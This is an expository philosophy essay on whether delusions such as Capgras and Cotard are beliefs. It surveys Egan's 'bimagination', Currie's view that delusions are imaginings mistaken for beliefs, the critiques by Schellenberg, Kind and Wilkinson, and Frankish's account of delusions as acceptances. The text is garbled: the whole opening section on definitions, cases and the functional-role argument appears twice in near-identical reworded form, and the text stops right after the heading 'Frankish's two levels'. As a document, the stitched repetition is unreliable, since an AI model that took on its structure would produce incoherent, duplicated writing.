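# In-between attitudes proposed for delusions: bimagination, acceptance and partial belief

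## Why do some delusions look like neither belief nor imagination?

A delusion is a conviction that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it, often as a symptom of schizophrenia, dementia or another psychiatric disorder. Psychiatrists usually take delusions to be beliefs. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines them as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Delusion*, 2009). A number of philosophers doubt that all delusions are beliefs, because some patients do not act on what they say, draw few conclusions from it, and show little of the emotion one would expect. Andy Egan, Keith Frankish and Eric Schwitzgebel have each proposed an alternative to belief for such patients.

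The Capgras delusion is the conviction that an impostor has replaced someone close, often a spouse. A man with this delusion says that the woman in his house is not his wife but a double who looks just like her. He is sincere, and nobody can talk him out of it. Yet he eats with this woman, sleeps beside her and lives with her much as he did before, and he never looks for his wife. This man is a composite of traits described in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a husband who makes no search, and cites a report of patients who cooperate and even flirt with the supposed impostor. *What are delusions?* (López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro, 2024) describes patients who behave towards the "impostor" as they did towards the partner.

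The Cotard delusion is the conviction that one is dead or has no body. One patient, LU, insisted in tears that she had died about two weeks earlier, yet she discussed possible causes of her death, such as flu, with her examiners and asked whether the hospital was heaven.

### What beliefs and imaginings normally do

Whether the Capgras patient believes what he says depends on what believing involves. Functionalists identify a mental state by its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes in thought, feeling and action. López-Silva and colleagues give the example of the belief that the cat is hungry. Hearing the cat meow near its feeder causes the belief, which then leads one to conclude that nobody has fed the cat for a while and to look for cat food.

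The standard role of belief has four parts. People form beliefs on evidence and revise them when the evidence changes. They reason from their beliefs and need to resolve contradictions between them. Beliefs guide action across situations, given the right desires. They also produce emotions that fit them, such as fear in a woman who believes there is a burglar downstairs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers agree on the links with evidence and behaviour. Inference and emotion are slightly less secure as marks of belief, though both come up constantly in the dispute over delusions.

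Imagination, unlike belief, is largely voluntary. To use an example from Bayne (2010), in *Delusions as Doxastic States*, a person can start imagining being Napoleon on a whim and stop just as easily. Imagining something requires no evidence, and evidence doesn't count against it, because an imagining, unlike a belief, isn't defective if it is false. People also keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. Bayne points out that consistency matters only within a given episode of imagining. Someone who imagines being on a lake in Peru cannot also be in a cellar in Paris in the same scene, but the scene doesn't conflict with their belief that they are sitting at home. Imagination also has little influence on action. An imagined disaster may make people shiver, but they don't usually pack their bags because of it.

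### Where the Capgras patient fits

The man's conviction has something like evidence behind it. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) summarises the most influential explanation. These patients still consciously recognise faces, but their automatic emotional response to familiar faces, measured through changes in the skin's electrical conductance, is weak or absent. The man therefore recognises his wife's face, but she feels wrong to him. A daydream needs no such prompt, and he could drop one at will, which he cannot do with this idea. In these respects his delusion is closer to belief, but a believer would be expected to revise it, and he never does, whatever his wife or his doctors tell him. Bayne recalls an odder case, a patient who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but readily recognised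 them when they spoke on the telephone. If he had believed in the impostors, he would presumably have asked his parents about them on the telephone. Beliefs do not normally come and go depending on whether one sees or hears the people they are about, but idle imaginings do not normally depend on a particular sight either.

If a double has replaced a man's wife, then she is somewhere else, somebody arranged the exchange, and the double has learned every private detail of the marriage. The patient who makes this claim pursues none of these inferences. López-Silva and colleagues note that such patients don't even try to explain away how much the impostor knows. In this respect the delusion resembles imagination, which people keep separate from the rest of what they think. But people who are imagining something can normally say so, while the deluded patient presents his claim as a plain fact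 about the woman in the room. When a clinician asked a patient with a delusion whether he really believed what he was reporting, he answered, "Of course! I'm not inventing it!"

Bayne contrasts patients who have delusions with philosophical sceptics, who hold that nobody knows anything but still say they know where they left their car keys. A sceptic who is challenged on this will see the tension and try to explain it away, perhaps by saying that we can have a low-grade sort of knowledge about things like car keys. Patients with delusions seem to see no tension. They treat the delusion as having replaced common sense, which is not how people treat a daydream.

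The man looks least like a believer in his conduct. He does not call the police or lock the bedroom door. But he tells people, including doctors, that his wife is an impostor, and he may well defend the claim with reasons when they object. Assertion is a kind of action, and sincere assertion is one of the things we rely on most in deciding what people believe. His talk therefore suggests that he believes the claim, though most of his other behaviour suggests that he is imagining it.

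His feelings are also hard to classify. A husband who believed that strangers had taken his wife would be frantic, but this one shows no concern. Other Capgras patients do worry about the missing person, as one would expect of a believer, but it is surprising that a believer would stay on good terms with the supposed impostor, as they do.

### The argument from functional role

From cases like this, critics of the idea that delusions are beliefs draw the following argument.

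1. A state is a belief only if it plays the functional role of a belief.
2. Some delusions do not play that role.
3. So those delusions are not beliefs.

One can dispute either premise. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, separates conceptual objections, which concern what the role of belief is, from empirical ones, which concern what patients are like. The conceptual side is harder to settle, because the role I have just set out is that of a textbook belief, and many things fall short of the textbook example of their kind but still belong to that kind.

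## Why do some delusions look like neither belief nor imagination?

A delusion is a conviction that a person maintains despite strong evidence against it, often as a symptom of schizophrenia, dementia or another psychiatric disorder. Psychiatrists ordinarily take delusions to be beliefs. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines them as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Delusion* (2009) discusses. Some philosophers doubt that all delusions are beliefs, because some patients do not act on what they say, draw few conclusions from it, and show little of the emotion one would expect. Andy Egan, Keith Frankish and Eric Schwitzgebel have each proposed an alternative to belief for such patients.

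The Capgras delusion is the conviction that an impostor has replaced someone close, often a spouse. A man with this delusion says that the woman in his house is not his wife but a double. He is sincere, and nobody can talk him out of it. Yet he still eats with her, sleeps beside her and lives with her much as before, and he never looks for his wife. This man is a composite drawn from the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a husband who makes no search, and cites a report of patients who cooperate and even flirt with the supposed impostor. López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro, in *What are delusions?* (2024), describe patients who carry on with the "impostor" as they did with the partner.

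The Cotard delusion, the conviction that one is dead or has no body, is even stranger. One patient, LU, insisted in tears that she had died about two weeks earlier, yet she discussed with her examiners what she might have died of, possibly flu, and wanted to know whether the hospital was heaven.

### What beliefs and imaginings normally do

Whether the Capgras patient believes what he says depends on what believing involves. Functionalists identify a mental state by its functional role, meaning its typical causes and its typical effects on thought, feeling and action. In an example from López-Silva and colleagues, hearing a cat meow near its feeder causes a person to believe that the cat is hungry. This belief leads the person to conclude that nobody has fed the cat for a while and to look for cat food.

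The standard role of belief has four parts. People form beliefs on evidence and revise them when the evidence changes. They reason from their beliefs, so one belief leads to others, and contradictions between them need to be resolved. Given the right desires, beliefs guide action across situations. Beliefs also produce fitting emotions, so a woman who believes there is a burglar downstairs is afraid. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers agree on belief's links with evidence and behaviour. Inference and emotion are slightly less secure marks of belief, though both come up often in the dispute over delusions.

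Imagination, unlike belief, is largely voluntary. People can start or stop imagining that they are Napoleon on a whim, to use an example from Bayne's *Delusions as Doxastic States* (2010). They need no evidence to imagine something, and evidence against it doesn't count against imagining it, because an imagining, unlike a belief, is not faulty for being false. People also keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. Bayne points out that consistency matters only within a given episode of imagining. Someone who imagines being on a lake in Peru cannot also be in a cellar in Paris in the same scene, but can still believe they are sitting at home without any conflict. Imagination also has little influence on action. Imagining a disaster may make people shiver, but they don't usually pack their bags because of it.

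### Where the Capgras patient fits

The man has something like evidence for his conviction. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, summarise the most influential explanation. These patients can still consciously recognise faces, but their automatic emotional response to a familiar face, which experimenters measure through changes in skin conductance, is weak or absent. The man's wife therefore looks like herself but feels unfamiliar to him. This makes his idea closer to a belief than to a daydream, which would need no such prompt and which he could drop at will. But he never revises the idea as one would expect a believer to, whatever his wife or his doctors tell him.

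Bayne recalls a patient who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but readily recognised them when they spoke on the telephone. If he had believed in the impostors, he would presumably have asked his parents about them during the call. Beliefs about people do not normally change depending on whether we see or hear them. The patient's attitude does not look like idle imagining either, since that does not normally depend on seeing a particular thing.

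If a double has replaced the man's wife, then she is somewhere else, somebody arranged the exchange, and the double has learned every private detail of the marriage. The man pursues none of these implications. López-Silva and colleagues note that such patients do not even try to explain how the impostor knows so much. This resembles the way people keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. But a person who is imagining something can normally say so, while the deluded patient presents his claim as a fact about the woman in the room. When asked whether he really believed what he was reporting, one patient with a delusion exclaimed, "Of course! I'm not inventing it!"

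Bayne contrasts patients who have delusions with philosophical sceptics, who hold that nobody knows anything but still claim to know everyday things, such as where they left their car keys. A sceptic challenged on this will see the tension and try to explain it away, perhaps by saying that we can have a low-grade sort of knowledge about car keys. Patients with delusions seem to see no tension. They treat the delusion as having replaced common sense, which people rarely do with a daydream.

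The man seems least like a believer when we look at his conduct. He does not call the police or lock the bedroom door. But he does tell people, including doctors, that his wife is an impostor, and he may well defend the claim with reasons when they object. Assertion is a kind of action, and sincere assertion is one of the things people most rely on in deciding what others believe. What he says therefore suggests belief, though most of his other behaviour suggests imagination.

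His feelings are also hard to classify. A husband who believed a stranger had replaced his wife would be frantic about her, but this man shows no concern. Other Capgras patients do worry about the missing person, as we would expect if they believed the delusion, yet they stay on good terms with the person they call an impostor, which we would not expect.

### The argument from functional role

From cases like this, critics of the idea that delusions are beliefs draw the following argument.

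1. A state is a belief only if it plays the functional role of a belief.
2. Some delusions do not play that role.
3. So those delusions are not beliefs.

One can challenge either premise of the argument. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (Wilkinson, 2013) separates conceptual objections, which concern the role of belief, from empirical ones, which concern what patients are like. The conceptual objections are harder to settle. The four-part role above describes a textbook belief, and many things differ from the textbook case but still belong to their kind. Marga Reimer compares delusions with penguins, which are very unusual birds but still birds. Bayne replies that a critic may prefer to compare them with whales, which seem to be fish but are not. The argument works only if the parts of the role that the patient lacks are essential to belief and not just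 typical of it. It also leaves open what the delusion is if it is not a belief.

### Belief with an excuse, or imagination in disguise

The doxastic view is that delusions are beliefs. *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (Bayne and Pacherie, 2005) argues that a belief has its usual effects only in normal circumstances. A man who keeps quiet about politics because someone is threatening him still has his political beliefs. His fear is an excusing condition, meaning it stops a real belief from having its usual effects. A Capgras patient, who says an impostor has replaced his wife, may likewise say or do little because he fears being hospitalised or seen as mad by his neighbours. Or the disturbance of feeling that made his wife seem strange might also have removed the alarm that would have sent him out to search for her. The second excuse fits better if he tells his doctors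 about the impostor, since he is then not hiding much. Lisa Bortolotti, who also defends the doxastic view, adds that ordinary people hold superstitions and contradictory opinions, and often fail to act on what they believe, yet no one concludes that these are not beliefs. Whether excuses explain more than a new category of attitude would is a separate dispute.

Gregory Currie, by contrast, accepts the argument's conclusion. He holds that delusions are imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs. The man imagines that a double has replaced his wife and falsely believes that he believes it. This false belief explains his sincerity, and the imagining explains nearly everything else, because imaginings are not constrained by evidence and seldom lead to action. Currie and his co-author Jureidini write of imaginings, in a passage that Wilkinson quotes, that "it is of their nature to co-exist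 with the beliefs they contradict". The man can therefore still believe, at some level, that the woman is his wife, which would explain why he treats her as his wife. It is less clear why he would not act on the belief he thinks he has.

### Patients who do act

Many patients, unlike the man at the dinner table, act on their delusions. Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, report on an 84-year-old man who told his wife that she was not his wife, demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police. She locked herself in the bathroom and he broke down the door. Some people with the Cotard delusion stop eating and washing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who thought he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe and later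 with a gun, and was hospitalised with bullet wounds. The argument from functional role requires that patients not act on their delusions in these ways.

Wilkinson writes that 18 per cent of Capgras cases involve violence against the supposed impostor, but names no source. The figure very probably originates in *Psychiatric, neurological and medical aspects of misidentification syndromes* (Förstl, Almeida and colleagues, 1991), a review of 260 case reports of delusions about the identity of people or places. Forty-six of the patients (17.7 per cent) had reportedly behaved violently. Only 174 of the 260 patients had the Capgras delusion, so the percentage covers a wider group than Wilkinson's claim does. Case reports are also a poor basis for any rate, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who attacks someone than one who doesn't. A later review of 255 Capgras cases found some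 form of aggression in 32 per cent and homicide in 4 per cent, according to a summary by the consumer publisher Bottom Line Inc.

To avoid relying on published cases, Currell and colleagues searched the electronic records of a mental health service in north London and found 34 patients with clear signs of the Capgras delusion. None had a record of physical violence towards the supposed impostor, though six had been verbally abusive or hostile, and fourteen thought that the impostor meant harm. If the true rate of violence among such patients were 18 per cent, the chance of finding no cases among 34 would be about 1 in 800. The sample is too small to show that the rate is close to zero (it could be as high as about 10 per cent). The study also depends on what clinicians chose to write down, though Currell and colleagues reasonably assume that a psychiatric service would record an assault.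 Some patients do become severely violent. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, collected 16 case reports of severe violence, 13 of them involving Capgras, but their review gives no rate because they looked only for violent patients.

Violence is a crude measure of whether a patient acts as a believer would. Most people who really thought a stranger had replaced their spouse would call the police, move out or look for their spouse rather than attack the stranger. Capgras patients could therefore often act on the delusion while rarely assaulting anyone, so a low rate of assault is not by itself evidence that they don't believe what they say.

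The puzzle concerns only some delusions, and the parties mostly accept this. Noordhof, in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, observes that many who deny that delusions are essentially beliefs allow that some involve beliefs, while some defenders of the doxastic view allow that some delusions are not beliefs. The argument is strongest for monothematic delusions, which are confined to a single theme and often have few connections with the rest of the patient's thinking and behaviour. Philosophers have tended to treat Capgras as the standard example, but in the London records it was usually not monothematic, since 25 of the 34 patients had other delusions as well.

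## What is bimagination, and how does Egan argue for it?

Currie holds that the Capgras patient imagines an impostor and wrongly thinks that he believes in one. Andy Egan agrees that the patient's state resembles imagination, but thinks it also resembles belief too closely to be just imagination. In his 2009 chapter *Imagination, Delusion, and Self-Deception*, Egan proposes that the patient is in a single state, which he calls bimagination, whose functional role lies between those of belief and imagination. A man who bimagines that a double has replaced his wife will say so sincerely, as a believer would, but the thought won't change most of his other opinions and habits.

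### Content and attitude

Egan assumes that thinking involves particular representations, each with a content and a role. In a passage Wilkinson quotes, Egan calls them "discrete representational items in the head". They needn't resemble sentences, and might be more like maps or models. Believing that there is an impostor in the kitchen and imagining it both require an item with that content. They differ in the item's role, meaning what produces it and what it affects.

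On this picture, anyone who doubts that the Capgras patient believes what he says can reinterpret either the content or the attitude. Someone who reinterprets the content might say the patient believes only that it is, in some respects, as if an impostor had replaced his wife. That belief would be true, his odd lack of feeling would support it, and it would give him no reason to search for anyone. But a man who meant only this could agree with his doctors that the woman is his wife and that she feels like a stranger to him, and the patient will not agree to that. Currie and Egan both keep the content and reinterpret the attitude.

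Egan doubts that delusions are beliefs, for reasons that Porcher (2015) includes among the objections in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?* He argues that the patient fails to revise the delusion, draws few conclusions from it (which he calls inferential circumscription) and acts on it in few situations (behavioural circumscription). The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had noticed the limits on behaviour by 1916, when he wrote that patients who professed to be dogs rarely barked. As for inference, Kind reports in *Why We Need Imagination* that Egan finds it unlikely that someone with the Capgras delusion will adopt an overall view of the world in which the replacement of his wife makes sense.

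Imagination fits no better, because patients take themselves to be stating the truth, are often frightened or angry, and sometimes attack the supposed impostor.

### Taking the role apart

Egan thinks it is a mistake to classify a delusion as whichever it resembles more, a belief or an imagining. Doing so assumes what he calls the all-or-nothing-roles view, on which a representation plays either the whole role of a belief or the whole role of an imagining, so no intermediate state is possible. Egan replies that each role is a collection of separate causal links, and that there is "no principled reason" why a representation could not have some of the links and lack others. We should therefore allow for a spectrum of states from plain imaginings to textbook beliefs, with some in the middle that are hard to classify.

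Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the four parts of belief's role (evidence, inference, action and emotion) can be either belief-like or imagination-like. That gives sixteen combinations. One is belief and another is imagination. The all-or-nothing view rules out the other fourteen, though nothing in the idea of a causal role seems to exclude them. These fourteen have little in common, however. One is unaffected by evidence yet guides everything the person does, while another responds perfectly to evidence yet has no effect on behavior. "Between belief and imagination" is therefore a loose description, and two patients who both bimagine something might behave quite differently. The husband who shares his meals with the double and the man who broke down a bathroom door to get at one would have to be in different places on the spectrum.

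So far this shows only that intermediate states are possible. Egan's evidence that some people are in them is that delusions have the mixture of features such a state would have. He also has to explain why such states aren't common, if the parts of a role can be separated so easily. His answer, which Sinhababu quotes in *Imagination and Belief*, is that they are "pretty maladaptive". A person who acts on a thought without checking it against the rest of what he knows will soon get into trouble, so we would expect the parts of belief's role to stay together in most people most of the time. This is a sensible explanation of why bimagination would be rare, but it isn't evidence that bimagination exists.

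Egan extends the idea to self-deception, where the second attitude is desire. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deceivers seem to acquire and keep a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence against it, and may behave as though they partly know the truth. For example, a father may refuse to accept strong evidence that his son has committed a terrible crime. On Egan's suggestion, his attitude may lie between believing that his son is innocent and wanting him to be. The father argues for his son's innocence as a believer would, but his attitude survives the evidence as a wish would, since wishes do not have to match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Egan for the idea that delusions share features with desires. Capgras is harder to explain this way than the father's case, because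 the patient rarely shows any sign of wanting his wife to be gone.

### Why not an imagining that the patient mistakes for a belief?

Currie's account of the patient's behaviour requires no new attitude, so if it works, bimagination is unnecessary. But the patient's false belief about his own state has wider effects than the account allows.

If the man believes that he believes his wife has been replaced, he will take the answer to be yes when he asks himself whether she has. Noordhof argues in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* that the belief about his belief will therefore have many of the same effects as the belief itself. It should make him worry about his wife and wonder what the double wants, so his failure to do so is still puzzling. Currie concedes that a person in this position is likely to end up believing in the impostor. He could say that the man's false belief about his own mind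 is unconscious and so has few effects, but then it would no longer explain why the man tells everyone that he believes in the impostor.

Neil Levy, in *Imagination and delusion*, makes a similar objection and adds some evidence that imaginings tend to turn into beliefs. People who think they can channel spirits may begin by pretending to. Channelling manuals tell novices to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones after being told that the feedback on their performance would be bogus. The feedback still affected how well they thought they had done. Levy takes them to have believed it. Noordhof explains the result differently, suggesting that the feedback served as an anchor. People asked whether the population of Chicago is 200,000 will then guess a lower figure than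 people asked whether it is five million, even though neither group believed the number they heard. The channelling example is perhaps better evidence, since some of these people do seem to end up believing. But nobody has shown that most imaginings become beliefs, and Currie's view requires only that some do not.

A second difficulty is that the man doesn't try to resolve an apparent contradiction in his beliefs. Since people can imagine what they believe to be false, Currie seems to have explained why it doesn't trouble the man that he also believes the woman is his wife. But the man doesn't know that he is imagining. As far as he can tell, he believes both that the woman is his wife and that she is not, and Noordhof asks why he doesn't try to resolve this. Currie might say that something distracts him. But a defender of the doxastic view can say the same about a man who really has two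 contradictory beliefs, so the explanation wouldn't depend on imagining.

Bayne and Pacherie also object that a patient with an impaired ability to tell his imaginings from his beliefs should mistake many of his imaginings for beliefs, but he seems to do so with only one or a few. Currie explains the mistake by saying that the patient fails to notice that he is producing the imagining himself, because it comes to him in response to a strange experience. Noordhof finds it unclear why this failure would produce only a false belief about the patient's own attitude. Someone who takes a thought to come from experience would ordinarily just believe it.

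Philip Gerrans has tried to repair the account. He describes the delusion as a thought that the patient cannot properly test, because it captures his attention and uses up the resources needed to test it, so it never becomes a genuine belief. Levy replies that this makes patients more rational than the rest of us, since ordinary people readily come to believe things, even bizarre things, that they have only imagined and never tested.

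Egan avoids most of these difficulties because he has only one state to explain. The patient asserts the delusion sincerely because his state causes him to, so Egan doesn't have to posit a mistake about the patient's own mind that persists for years without spreading. But Egan still has to explain why the patient calls his attitude a belief. *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination* (2019) uses this point against the theory that people learn their own attitudes by interpreting their own behaviour. If the patient's behaviour is intermediate, as Egan thinks, then a patient who interprets it correctly should report an intermediate state, and no patient does. This may be only because ordinary speakers have no word for bimagination. Someone who has to choose between "I believe it" and "I'm imagining it" will choose the first if he is prepared to defend the claim. Levy's evidence is also a problem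 for Egan. If half-serious imaginings turn into beliefs so easily, something must stop the patient's bimagining from doing the same, and Egan doesn't say what.

### Schellenberg on getting lost in a game

Susanna Schellenberg (2013), in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, argues that healthy people can also be in intermediate states. Her main examples are children at play and method actors. A girl who pretends to be a crocodile stretches out her arms to serve as jaws. At first she is well aware that this is a game. As she becomes absorbed, she stops thinking about that and, Schellenberg claims, comes close to taking it to be true that she is a crocodile. Schellenberg holds that a state must at least involve taking something to be true to count as a belief, so the girl's state has seamlessly become somewhat like a belief. Schellenberg concludes that imagining and believing must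 lie on a continuum.

Schellenberg compares imagination and belief to red and yellow. The two colours really differ and each has clear cases, but some shades don't comfortably count as either. Similarly, a pure imagining involves no degree of belief, a pure belief involves no degree of imagining, and many states are mixtures. Philosophers often draw the mind as a diagram of boxes, with beliefs in one and imaginings in another, but Schellenberg puts both in the same box. She says that if we think of the two attitudes as clusters of roles, a person moves along the continuum by losing roles typical of imagination and gaining roles typical of belief. This is very close to Egan's picture.

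Schellenberg's argument would help Egan by showing that philosophers need intermediate states to explain people other than psychiatric patients. It also creates a problem for his claim that these states are rare because they are harmful. Schellenberg thinks immersion is good for us. Children who play chase are practising for real danger, and they learn more when they are more deeply absorbed. If every absorbed child is in a hybrid state, such states are neither rare nor especially maladaptive. Egan could reply that the harm comes from being unable to leave the state, whereas the girl in the crocodile game can leave it when someone calls her in for tea.

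But the girl probably doesn't come close to believing that she is a crocodile. Kind imagines two children deep in a game of being cats, who meow when spoken to and paw at the door. They probably won't eat a bowl of cat food if someone puts it in front of them. In a similar case from Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett, which Sinhababu retells, a mother is drawn into her daughter's game and becomes completely absorbed in being a police officer. She won't call the police department to ask why it hasn't paid her. Schellenberg might answer that the mother's state has gained only some of the roles of belief, and that these don't include supporting inferences about her salary. That answer is consistent, but the roles it has gained then seem to be mostly fluency and lack of self-consciousness, and a person can act fluently in a game without taking it to be real.

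The seamlessness is even weaker evidence. Kind points out that people can pass from love to hate, or from enjoyment to disgust, without passing through a state that is a bit of each. Sinhababu compares seeing food on one's plate with believing that it is there. The belief follows the sight so smoothly that nobody notices the transition, yet seeing and believing are different states. It is also odd to rely on the girl's experience, because by Schellenberg's description the immersed girl isn't thinking about whether she is imagining. If she crossed a sharp boundary between imagining and believing, she would be badly placed to notice.

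### Kind on beliefs that have not sunk in

Kind argues that the roles of belief and imagination are less rigid than Egan supposes. A woman whose husband has just died might switch the alarm off quickly so as not to wake him, pour two glasses of wine when she makes dinner, and expect a message from him when her phone buzzes. She believes that he is dead but hasn't quite lost the belief that he is alive. Although her belief that he is dead isn't playing a belief's usual role, nobody would say that she is halfway between believing it and imagining it.

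Imaginings can also depart from their usual role. A child who imagines a monster in the closet knows that there isn't one, because his parents have just looked, but he is terrified anyway and insists that they leave the light on. An adult who cannot reach her partner by phone imagines that he is having an affair, knows that he is busy at work, and still leaves him increasingly hostile messages. Kind regards these as imaginings with unusually wide effects. If we can accept this much variation within both belief and imagination, she thinks, delusions give us no reason to add a third attitude.

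The bereaved woman shows that a state can be a belief while lacking a good part of belief's usual role, but it is less clear that she is a good model for the Capgras patient. When someone reminds her that her husband is dead, she doesn't dispute it, and she puts the second glass away and grieves. Her belief has its normal effects whenever she attends to it, and her lapses come from habit. The Capgras patient can be talking about the impostor, with his full attention on the subject, and still show no interest in where his wife has gone. The widow's belief will also come to affect the rest of her life over time, whereas a delusion can last for years without doing so.

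Kind's argument also leaves open where the variation stops. If beliefs can lack much of the role of belief, and imaginings can have effects well beyond those of a normal imagining, then some possible state will be about equally far from both. Even if that state must be one or the other, we can't work out which from the examples of the widow and the child with the monster. Those are easy to classify because we know how each person came to be in that state and what would happen if we reminded them of the facts. Noordhof, who also discusses bereavement, thinks the choice depends on which description explains more, and that bimagination does badly by this standard because Egan made it to fit the case.

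Sinhababu thinks we can explain why the delusion is so isolated without changing the idea of belief. The explanation starts from the patient's missing feeling of familiarity. People with prosopagnosia have the reverse problem. They cannot say whose face they are looking at, but may keep some of the feeling. In one study, a patient identified which of two faces he had seen before only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but preferred the familiar one 70 per cent of the time. Sinhababu argues that losing only the feeling, as Capgras patients do, will affect only a few beliefs. If you woke up and your skin looked blue, and kept looking blue, you would probably come to believe it was blue, without knowing why and without changing your other beliefs much. Your confidence might fade when you hadn't seen yourself for a while and return when you looked at your hands.

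This fits some of the evidence fairly well. The patient who recognised his parents on the telephone but took them for impostors when he saw them resembles a person who doubts in the dark that he is blue. But it doesn't explain the lack of concern. Blue skin has few consequences for the rest of one's life, so it is reasonable to change little else. Losing one's wife to a double has many, and a husband would have reason to start looking for her even without a theory of how it happened.

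### Is there one thing to classify?

Egan, Currie and most of their critics agree that a delusion is an item inside the patient's mind, but disagree about what kind of item it is. Wilkinson denies that it is an inner item at all. He takes his view of belief from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, for whom believing is a relation between an agent and a possible state of affairs, such as there being water ahead. In Marcus's example, a man and his dog are lost in a desert and both hurry towards a mirage. We have as much reason to say that the dog believes there is something to drink there as to say that the man does, and asking what sentence is in the dog's head seems beside the point. On Marcus's 1995 definition, an agent believes that a state of affairs obtains if and only if the agent will act as if it did, given the agent's desires, needs and other beliefs and the external circumstances.

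If this is right, to say that a patient believes his wife has been replaced is to say how he takes the world to be, and his conduct is the best guide to that. The belief is not something stored in him that causes his talk of impostors. Wilkinson discusses a Capgras patient known as Fred, who once urged his wife, Wilma, to come with him to report Wilma missing. But most of the time he was pleased to have the "double" there, and Wilma said that he treated her as he had when they were courting. Another patient, DS, calmly said of his father's supposed impostor, "He's a nice guy, doctor, but he's not my father". Wilkinson concludes that some patients do not believe what they sincerely say. He sees no need to explain their words by a further attitude, such as an imagining or a bimagining, and leaves it to scientists to find out what causes them to speak this way.

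Two parts of Egan's argument are weaker if Wilkinson is right. The first is the appeal to evidence. Wilkinson holds that sensitivity to evidence makes a belief a good one but has nothing to do with whether it is a belief. If a mad scientist implanted a conviction in your brain and you were disposed to act on it, you would believe it, even though you had no grounds for it. So Egan has to rest his case on what patients fail to infer, do and feel. The second is the claim that bimagination lies between believing and imagining. Wilkinson says that imagining is a conscious episode, while believing is a standing disposition. A man who cowers from a hallucinated lion imagines the lion and, because of that, believes it is there. If someone can do both at once, and the first can cause the second, it is hard to see them as two ends of a continuum. Schellenberg's continuum would have the same problem.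 In *Delusions and Everyday Life*, Lavin and O'Brien also want to stop asking which attitude a delusion is and ask instead what it is a delusion of.

Wilkinson's verdict on patients is less well supported than his criticism of the question. Fred tried at least once to report his wife missing, and Marcus's definition doesn't cover someone who acts as if something were true on some days and not on others. Wilkinson also gives speech less weight than other conduct because it carries little risk, as when someone says that a bridge is safe without having to walk across it. But a man who tells a psychiatrist that his wife is an impostor does take a risk, since he may well be put in hospital.

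The dog in the desert makes it plausible that a creature could have beliefs without the kind of representations Egan describes, and so that they are not part of what belief is. Human beings might still have them. If they do, bimagination remains a hypothesis about how some human minds work, and to support it Egan would need evidence that the same representation produces the patient's assertions and fails to produce a search. If they don't, bimagination cannot be what makes Fred talk about a double.

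Egan's attack on the all-or-nothing view does not depend on how this turns out, because what he says about the roles of representations can be restated as a claim about people. Someone who sincerely asserts something usually also reasons from it, acts on it and has feelings to match, but some of these can be present without the others, as they were in Fred, whatever was going on in his head. Wilkinson needs this claim as much as Egan does, since he too holds that a patient can sincerely assert something without being disposed to act on it. He differs from Egan in thinking that such a patient simply does not believe what he asserts.

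## What would it mean for a delusion to be an acceptance or a policy?

Neither Egan nor Wilkinson explains why a patient's speech in particular should differ from the rest of his behaviour, but Keith Frankish offers an explanation. He thinks that a patient with a delusion has committed himself to a claim, much as a lawyer commits herself to her client's innocence, and that people show commitments of this kind mainly in what they say and how they argue.

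Frankish (2014), in *Are Delusions Acceptances?*, concludes that a delusion is an attitude closely tied to language, which philosophers call acceptance. His reason is that we might never guess what these patients think if they didn't tell us. Someone with the Cotard delusion may seem withdrawn and neglect herself, but an observer who had not heard her talk would be unlikely to work out that she thinks she is dead. One early patient arranged a funeral, but most do nothing like that.

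### Accepting without believing

A lawyer may privately suspect that her client is guilty but still take his innocence as a premise in her work. She argues for it, looks for witnesses who would support it, and plans the defence around it. She has accepted that he is innocent, meaning she has committed to using this proposition in her conscious reasoning and decisions.

L. Jonathan Cohen, one of the philosophers who developed the idea, described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of treating it as true when deciding what to think or do. People can choose a policy but not what feels true to them. The lawyer can't make herself believe that her client is innocent just because he hired her, but she can accept his innocence from the day she takes the case.

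Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, focuses more on how acceptance varies with the situation. He argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that one would not accept in another. A couple planning building work, for example, might take it for granted that the work will cost the highest figure the builder mentioned, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster, though they would happily bet on a lower figure. Beliefs don't vary in this way. As Noordhof explains Bratman's view, they form the default background to all of a person's deliberations, even if she sometimes forgets one or sets it aside. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from supposing and pretending. The couple are doing more than either, because they actually put the extra money aside.

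Unlike ordinary belief, the lawyer's attitude has a practical motive and is restricted to her work. Only the first of these features is easy to attribute to delusions, since a Capgras patient makes his claim to anyone who will listen. The lawyer also knows that she is only accepting her client's innocence, whereas the patient thinks he believes that someone close to him has been replaced by an impostor.

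### Frankish's two levels

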